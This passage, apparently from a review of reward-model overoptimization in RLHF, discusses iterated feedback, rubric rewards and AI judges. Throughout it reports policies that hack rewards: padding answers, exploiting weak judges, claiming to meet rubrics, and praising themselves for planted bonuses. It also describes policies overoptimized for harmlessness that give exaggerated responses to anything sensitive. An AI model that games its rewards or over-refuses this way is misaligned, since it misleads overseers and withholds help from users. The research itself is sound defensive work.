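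DeepSeek-GRM can score an answer by writing up to 32 assessments and adding up their scores. Another reward model predicts whether each assessment is sound, which helps to exclude bad ones. Liu and colleagues report that extra sampling improved accuracy more than using a larger model did, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

This sampling is a kind of ensemble whose members all share one network. It averages out the random error in individual assessments, but it also makes any consistent bias more likely to determine which answer scores higher. Suppose a flawed answer scores one point higher on average than a better one, and the gap between their scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The flawed answer then scores higher 60% of the time on a single assessment and 92% of the time on the sum of 32 independent assessments.

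High accuracy on one benchmark may not even carry over to another. Among the public models in Liu and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest score on Reward Bench, at 94.1, but the lowest average over all the benchmarks, at 66.9. GPT-4o scored only 86.7 on Reward Bench but had the highest average, at 71.3.

The best evidence on whether the extra accuracy produces a better assistant is discouraging. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than their direct ones but usually produced worse policies. Their models were fairly small and wrote only short stories, though, so reasoning may still help in other tasks.

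### Five million more prompts

"More data" can mean more comparisons for training the reward model or more prompts for training the policy. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tried adding prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They started with one million prompts and collected about five million more, mostly for maths, coding, instruction-following and creative writing. They trained policies with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters.

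The new prompts made no difference. The policy trained on the combined set had an overall test score of 37.7, the same as the smaller policy trained on the original million. Performance on the combined set peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. For most tasks, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave it a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie. On reasoning tasks the reference was a known solution. On other tasks it was the best of several answers from the reference policy, as ranked by an ordinary reward model. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's answer beat the reference. The researchers read the answers and found that a substantial share of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that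 exploited the reward model. These problems were more common and more severe at higher scores.

Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for the type of task, and added them to the original million. The policy then kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while a policy trained on the original prompts levelled off. Raising the share from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results worse. The researchers conclude that good prompts are scarce. Their scores suggest, more specifically, that the larger shares added prompts from the range where the reward was already unreliable. If 90% of prompts scored above 0.5, the lowest 10% are roughly the ones on which the policy had not yet appeared to beat the reference.

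They also blame a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A reward model without known solutions readily detected large differences between answers but had trouble with small ones. They argue that a policy that learns the large differences early becomes repetitive before it has learned the small ones. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured differences by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into another, which they admit is crude.

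Tasks differed in how long training on them continued to pay off:

| Source of the reward | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Mechanical checks, such as running the code | the end of training |
| Comparison with a known solution | about step 2,800 |
| Preference-based reward, with no known solution | about step 2,100, then declined |

The researchers therefore trained on coding and maths first and added the other tasks later. This order and the selected prompts together raised the larger policy's score on the harder of their two test sets from 34.0 to 35.4. Human evaluators also rated it higher, at 67.6 against 64.4. The improvements were largest in science and coding, which means much of the benefit came from rewards that depend less on preference judgements.

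This study is good evidence that training a policy on more prompts can't overcome a flawed reward. It provides little evidence about the value of more feedback, because nobody compared answers to the five million new prompts and used the results to improve the reward model. If anything, the failure shows where new judgements would have been useful.

### More comparisons for the reward model

Reward models tend to improve with more labels, though the choice of labels matters. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions. In one experiment, they used all the questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the share of questions used from one eighth to all of them. Both changes made the reward model better at picking correct solutions to new questions. For the same total number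 of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question.

These labels recorded whether each solution was correct, and the test was best-of-$n$ selection. The result therefore shows smooth improvement in a reward model trained on accurate labels, in a field where accuracy is easy to check. In the same study, the policies achieved only part of the gains that the reward models produced under best-of-$n$, so a trained policy would probably benefit less.

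A large dataset can also lack the comparisons that matter most. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two answers to continue from. This was an efficient way to find bad answers, but it gave the reward model few examples of an excellent response to a dangerous request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the user's mind.

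Many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training data, where there were few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the range. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policies were overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. Collecting more conversations in the same way would have added mostly examples from the low end of the harmlessness range.

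### Retraining on the policy's own answers

The same thing happens more generally as a policy improves. The reward model was trained on the reference policy's answers, and the trained policy starts to write answers that are better than nearly all of those, or at least very different. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They give three possible reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores.

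They also ran a simple test for overoptimization. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the score from the one used in training rose above the other's. This happened sooner with smaller reward models. Both models were trained on judgments from the same crowdworkers, so they probably shared some errors, and the training score may have overstated the policy's quality by more than the gap between them showed.

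The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers the policy now gives. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this procedure, known as iterated or online RLHF, as a loop in which developers train the reward model on the comparisons so far, train the policy against it, and then sample new pairs of answers from the updated policy for people to compare. The developers of Claude and the Llama models have used versions of this procedure.

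Bai and colleagues were early users of fresh feedback. Crowdworkers preferred their online-trained models, so fresh feedback improved a real assistant according to human judges, which no simulation can show. However, the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions, which suggests that some reward-model error remained.

### What repeated rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of such a loop. In one long run, the gold reward at a distance $d$ from the reference policy is

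$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Now divide the same distance into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. Two assumptions make the sum easy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, and distances add up, so that each round covers $d/k$. One round then contributes

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Multiplying by $k$, and using $\log(d/k) = \log d - \log k$, gives the total:

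$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Compared with a single run, the $k$ rounds add $\beta d\log k$, which does not depend on $\alpha$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, which Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, the effect of ordinary noise in the scores. Fresh feedback of the same quality is just as noisy, so it does not reduce this loss, only the losses that grow with distance from the data.

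The formula also gives the new peak. Each round can go as far as a single run could before its own reward model fails, so $k$ rounds reach $k$ times the distance and $k$ times the height. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Rounds | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | Highest gold reward | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.72 | 30 |
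| 4 | 3.24 | 5.44 | 118 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 10.87 | 473 |

This can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because dividing even a fixed total distance into ever shorter rounds would then give unlimited reward. The reward grows without limit because the formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, where every new round starts. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail below some minimum distance per round. Their alternative formula, which replaces $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, has a finite slope at $d = 0$, so dividing a fixed distance into more rounds brings the total reward closer to $\alpha d$ but never above it.

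A finite slope also makes more sense in theory. Bai and colleagues explain why reward should at first grow in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. A small policy change of size $\epsilon$ changes the average reward in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the KL divergence in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so $d$ also changes in proportion to $\epsilon$. On this account, fresh feedback lets a developer repeat the early, efficient part of training, but at best it keeps the gain in reward per unit of $d$ from falling.

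The most worrying assumption is that the coefficients stay constant. This requires each new reward model to score the improved policy's answers as accurately as the first one scored the original policy's answers. Bai and colleagues' finding on high-scoring pairs suggests that this gets harder as the policy improves.

### Four simulated rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the RLHF loop four times. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers repeated almost every setting with eight random seeds.

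In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below its starting level beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy each round kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence and reached a higher peak. Improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

Part of the benefit came from the fresh answers and part from the larger number of labels. Wolf and colleagues tested this by varying the reward model's training data. With only the latest 1,000 labels, the fourth round was still much better than the first, even though both rounds used the same amount of data. Pooling the labels from all four rounds was better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A mixed sample of constant size was only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

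Combining the successive reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With 70 million parameters per model, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using the newest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point in each round made a large difference. Restarting from the reference policy was the safest. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimized. Their answers had lost variety, and their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy produced steady improvement, but the results did not catch up with those from restarting at the reference policy.

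These results count against the most optimistic reading of Gao and colleagues' prediction, in which every round adds as much as the last, but they don't fully test the prediction. The best variant restarted the policy each round, so distances did not add up across rounds and the variant gained only from its better reward models. The runs that carried on from the previous round's policy are closer to the formula's setting, but the researchers let each round continue far past its peak. A fairer test would use many short rounds and stop each one early. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for policies that carry on.

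The simulation was also tiny. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a first round with labels for only 1,000 prompts may have been unusually easy to improve on. A gold model supplied all the labels, so the simulation again leaves out rater error.

### How retraining can reinforce an error

In Wolf and colleagues' runs, retraining made the reward model more accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also make it less accurate. The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, but standard training treats the current reward model as fixed. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, these answers fill the next training set, and the next reward model may have errors that the policy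 can exploit again.

They derive the reward that a policy would pursue if it took the next reward model into account. It equals the current score plus a correction for how training on the answer would change the reward model. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns numerical scores $r$ of true quality $U$, the correction is

$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

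where $\nabla_\phi r$ measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters $\phi$. The correction is negative for an overrated answer and positive for an underrated one. It is largest where a little training would change the score a lot, which is typical of answers the reward model knows little about.

True quality is unknown in practice, so the researchers also propose an estimate. They compare an answer's scores from the newest reward model and the previous one. If the newest score is lower, the answer was probably overrated, and the policy gets less reward for it.

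In a small artificial task with a known best action, the standard loop first approached that action and then drifted away, while the corrected version, which had access to true quality, converged. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger reward model reduced it substantially. The reward model also learned from only the 50 most recent samples. A model that forgets old data and can't fit all the new data at once may keep correcting some errors while introducing others, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all the labels works best.

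There is less evidence from language models. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds. Another copy of Llama supplied the preferences, and only the last layer of the reward model was trained. An AI judge then compared answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. The version that used the estimate won 242 comparisons against the standard loop, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that consulted the source of the preferences during selection won 440 and lost 256, but it used information that a developer would have to pay for. These results suggest that the correction helps a little, but they don't establish that the standard loop collapses in a language model of realistic size.

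### Whether a peak belongs to one reward model

A strong argument for optimism is that every curve with a peak comes from training a policy against a fixed reward model, so the peak is a property of that one model. When the policy starts to give an overrated answer often, raters see it and reject it, and the next reward model scores it correctly. On this view, overoptimization is partly useful because it exposes the errors that most need correcting.

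The three-answer example from the first section shows how efficient fresh feedback can be. The reward model in that example scores the rare answer C slightly above the best answer, A. About 4% of pairs drawn from the reference policy compare C with another answer. After optimization with $\lambda = 0.01$, the policy gives C 23% of the time, and 36% of random pairs compare C with A. The same number of labels therefore includes nine times as many comparisons that could expose the error. Once C's score falls below A's, the peak disappears.

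However, a real assistant has an enormous number of possible answers like C. Correcting one may only shift the policy to another, and the overoptimization that remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that policies and evaluators trained in turn often end up with the same blind spots. The errors might still get smaller and rarer with each round, as they did in that simulation, but nobody has run enough rounds at a large enough scale to show whether they shrink towards zero.

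Raters also see only what the policy writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* points out that the standard loop relies on the policy's randomness to produce new answers. An excellent answer that the reward model underrates becomes rarer with training, so the loop is much better at correcting scores that are too high than scores that are too low. The loss of variety that both Shen and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues observed worsens this imbalance.

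The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the iterated procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming. As the assistant improves and its answers get closer in quality, it also takes more votes to identify the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer an answer 73% of the time if it is one point better and 52.5% of the time if it is a tenth of a point better. A majority vote needs about ten independent votes in the first case and about 1,100 in the second to have a 95% chance of picking the better answer. A reward model can pool information from many pairs and so needs far fewer votes per pair, but the number still rises as the gap narrows. This adds to the steeply diminishing returns from comparisons that Aouad and colleagues measured.

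Developers can collect fresh feedback less often by making better use of the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the answers the reward model learned from and those the policy now gives. Its method uses only the original comparisons to repeatedly adjust the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's answers. It reached a higher final reward than standard PPO. The method gets more out of comparisons that resemble the policy's new answers, but it can't supply judgements on kinds of answers no rater has seen, so developers still need some fresh feedback.

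Rater error is the hardest problem for the optimist, because the loop corrects only the mistakes that raters notice. If C scores too highly because raters themselves like it, they will confirm its score in the 36% of pairs that compare it with A, and the policy will give it more often in the next round. Fresh feedback then makes the policy worse as efficiently as it would otherwise improve it, since each round shows raters more of the answers they overrate and trains the next reward model on their approval.

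## Experiments with rubrics and AI judges

Rewarding answers for meeting a rubric is one way to avoid the errors that raters share, because the reward no longer depends on whether a rater liked the answer. In experiments from 2026, answer quality still rose and then fell under rubric rewards, much as it does with learned reward models.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a common way to produce rubrics. A language model reads a prompt and a good reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The labels determine how much each criterion counts.

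Generated criteria can be odd. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the ages at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some of its 16 criteria require the correct age range, stated briefly. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". An answer that met all 16 would be much longer than most parents want.

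Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are positive, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Most of these experiments train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

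with $\mu$ for the group's average reward and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect, because it raises all the rewards equally.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can turn a small marking error into a large one. Suppose seven of eight answers get the same reward and the judge wrongly credits the eighth with one extra criterion. That answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, whether the criterion is worth 1% of the reward or 30%. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a case study of a job-search system, suggests this sensitivity is why one of its GRPO runs did slightly worse than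 the model it started from. The problem may grow as the answers in a group become more alike. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score no longer distinguished between them.

There are good reasons to expect rubrics to work better than a single learned score. Each criterion is a narrow question, and the judge is usually a large general model rather than one trained on a limited set of comparisons. A criterion such as "gives the peak age as 2 to 3 years" also applies in the same way to unusual and ordinary answers, so the judge should need to extrapolate less. Developers can also read the criteria and fix bad ones.

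Two kinds of error remain. The judge can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, and the rubric can omit something that matters. A better judge can reduce only the first kind.

### Weak and strong judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) measured the two kinds separately. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) later marked the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between the two scores came from the judges.

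On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

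Part of the rise under the weak judge may occur because the policy has already learned most of what it can. Mistaken credits then make up a larger share of new credits, even if the judge errs no more often than before. The panel's total score is therefore a better guide to quality. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising.

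Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote, followed a similar course:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The score's peak gain was about a third larger under the stronger judge than under the weak one. Under the weak judge, the score had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450 (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). Under the strong judge, the score levelled off after about step 300, but training ended too soon to show whether it would later decline.

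Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies reached higher panel scores, and the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose by about 25 points at every size. So over this range, more capable policies gained more from the weak judge without exploiting it noticeably more.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 cases in which the training judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unexplained, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that such mistakes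 are a limitation of rubric marking in general. Both judges are OpenAI models, so another possible explanation is that they learned similar habits.

A cruder exploit is for an answer to claim that it is correct or satisfies the rubric. *OPD Before RL* flagged 3,082 answers that did this. Their score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge graded them again with instructions not to reward such claims alone.

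Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. At each check, the policy writes answers with the rubric in view. The signal is the average, per token, of

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})$$

over those answers. The closer it is to zero, the more the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it gives when it can see the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. This could help a developer stop near the peak, though it wouldn't raise the peak.

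### What the rubric leaves out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared it with the untrained policy on 500 prompts. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

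| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length. The policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, but the share of criteria it met for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

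A stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality but did not eliminate it. Across the four main runs, quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. Quality in science fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

However, the instructions for judging without the rubric favored short answers. They told the judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list containing several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, so a longer answer could lose points even if the same share of its claims were wrong. In the researchers' analysis, meeting more inclusion criteria was associated with more incorrect claims but not with a higher proportion of them. More false statements are still worse for a patient, but judges with other instructions might have preferred the trained policy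 more often. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

The job-search study more directly compared two versions of its model. One was trained on an earlier, simpler rubric that had no penalty for copying the user's profile word for word, and the other on a fuller rubric. An independent judge scored the first version −0.646 and the second +0.559. A developer could have prevented this large loss by adding one criterion to the simpler rubric.

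A rubric can also contain the right criteria and combine them badly. Suppose a patient needs an ambulance, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the patient to call one. An answer that does this and meets four other criteria scores 0.5. An answer that never mentions an ambulance but meets seven other criteria scores 0.7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical consultations. One trained policy wrote 2,165 characters before it said to call 911. As training increased the policy's coverage of the rubric, its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria that training had not used. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

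Rubric training doesn't always produce such false gains. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a rubric based on subject experts' judgement. Two judges from other model families, given correct reference answers but not the rubric, also found that the answers had improved. The reference answers make their verdicts more credible than an unaided impression of quality. This shows that a good rubric can produce real gains, but not how long they last under further training.

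### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues followed the rise and fall of quality more closely and tried to prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each model's answers to separate test prompts with their own rubrics.

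For the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper in science, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% and then fell 21.5 points by step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer in science reached the length limit.

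The researchers suspected that a fixed rubric rewards the model for learning such templates. For example, an opening that satisfies "well-organized" earns credit at every training step and on every prompt with that criterion. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random portion of the criteria out of the reward at each step. It scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

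To see why this might help, let $a_k$ be an answer's weighted lead over its group's average on criterion $k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\sum_k a_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

When $f = 0.5$, an answer that leads by 4 points on one criterion has the same average lead, 2 points, as an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four. The standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that exploits one criterion therefore earns a more variable reward than a broad improvement, and the policy should learn it more slowly. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

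The gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies were:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In medicine, dropout barely moved the peak, and the decline after the peak was smaller. Even the smaller decline may be due to chance, because almost every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine twice with 50% dropout, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The one run without dropout averaged 23.2. The 3.1-point difference between the two identical runs was larger than the 2-point benefit of dropout at 8 billion parameters.

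The 7-point benefit in science is more convincing, and the peak was about 2 points higher, but gold reward fell 16.4 points from that peak by step 600. When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the training data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead in both subjects.

In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse average than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement half the time. Dropping near-duplicates this way raised the 8-billion-parameter model's averages by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

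Rubric Dropout works somewhat like an ensemble made from different subsets of one rubric, with no extra calls to the judge. But the same judge scores every subset, and no subset can include a requirement that the full rubric lacks.

### How far to trust an AI gold score

The scores that show these declines also come from AI judges. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a biased gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down without bending it. That holds if the bias is constant. But they acknowledge that the curve could bend if the gold judge penalizes a style that the policy adopts late in training, even if the answers are no less useful. The placeholder lists make it unlikely that this explains the whole decline in science, but the decline of about 3 points in medicine is easier to doubt.

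Mahmoud and colleagues checked their judges against medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which counts passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge matched them at just over 80. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the panel may well be wrong, so some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected in medicine may have been deserved.

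The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these rubrics. Like the accuracy figures for reward models, the comparison shows how well the judges grade ordinary answers. The judges may do worse on answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge.

Gold scores can also contradict each other. The medical policy trained with the strong judge improved from 0.214 to 0.316 on HealthBench, yet the panel without a rubric usually preferred the untrained policy. HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including content, so it may reward the same padding as the training rubrics. A second AI judge provides good evidence that a training judge gave undeserved credit, and it is useful for comparing training methods, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether the final answers are better for people. Neither group of researchers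 had human experts compare the trained and untrained policies.

### Planting the errors

Another way to study judge error is to create it deliberately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary AI judge's score when an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight runs, each pairing one feature with either instruction-following or health prompts. They recorded the score without the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy started to exploit the bonus.

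In six runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The policy never exploited blessings in instruction-following or the format in health. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare there for the policy to discover in time. A flaw in a reward may therefore do no harm during a run of ordinary length, though the policy might still find it in a longer run.

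How soon the hacking began seemed to depend on how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. The odds ratio below is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer:

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction-following | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
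| Instruction-following | format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. Training makes features that often appear in good answers more common, even before the policy exploits them. This may be why hacked answers so often contain the same headings, lists and disclaimers as good ones.

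The harm also varied. The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. The policies that exploited particular words and blessings still improved a little, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, but the policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The size of the bonus probably made these flaws easier to find than natural ones. The score without the bonus also came from an AI judge, which has its own biases.

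The researchers then gave a language-model agent the training logs, without telling it about the bonus, and asked when the hacking began. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of theirs, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. A developer could use such an agent to decide when to stop training, but this test couldn't measure false alarms because all six runs contained hacking.

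### Repairing rubrics before training

Stopping early limits the harm from a bad rubric, but developers can also look for its gaps before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The generated rubric checked only the name of the city, so the answer got full marks.

The RubricArmor method deliberately searches for answers that satisfy every rubric criterion despite a serious defect. A language model writes a candidate answer, and a quality judge confirms that the defect is real. A repair step then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

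The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

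Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with single-attempt rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. A stronger 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 40.0% to 41.7% and 42.4% respectively, so repair made much less difference. These scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, are for finished policies, so they don't show whether repair moved the peak, softened the decline or only made early training more efficient.

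In the main experiments, one Gemini model wrote the bad answers, judged their defects and repaired the rubric, so a fault that this model can't recognize would stay uncorrected. The policy also produces far more answers during training than seven rounds of attack can cover. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training, which would let developers work from the answers the policy actually gives, though a person or a model would still have to identify what was wrong with them.

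## Studies of whether human raters can tell better from worse

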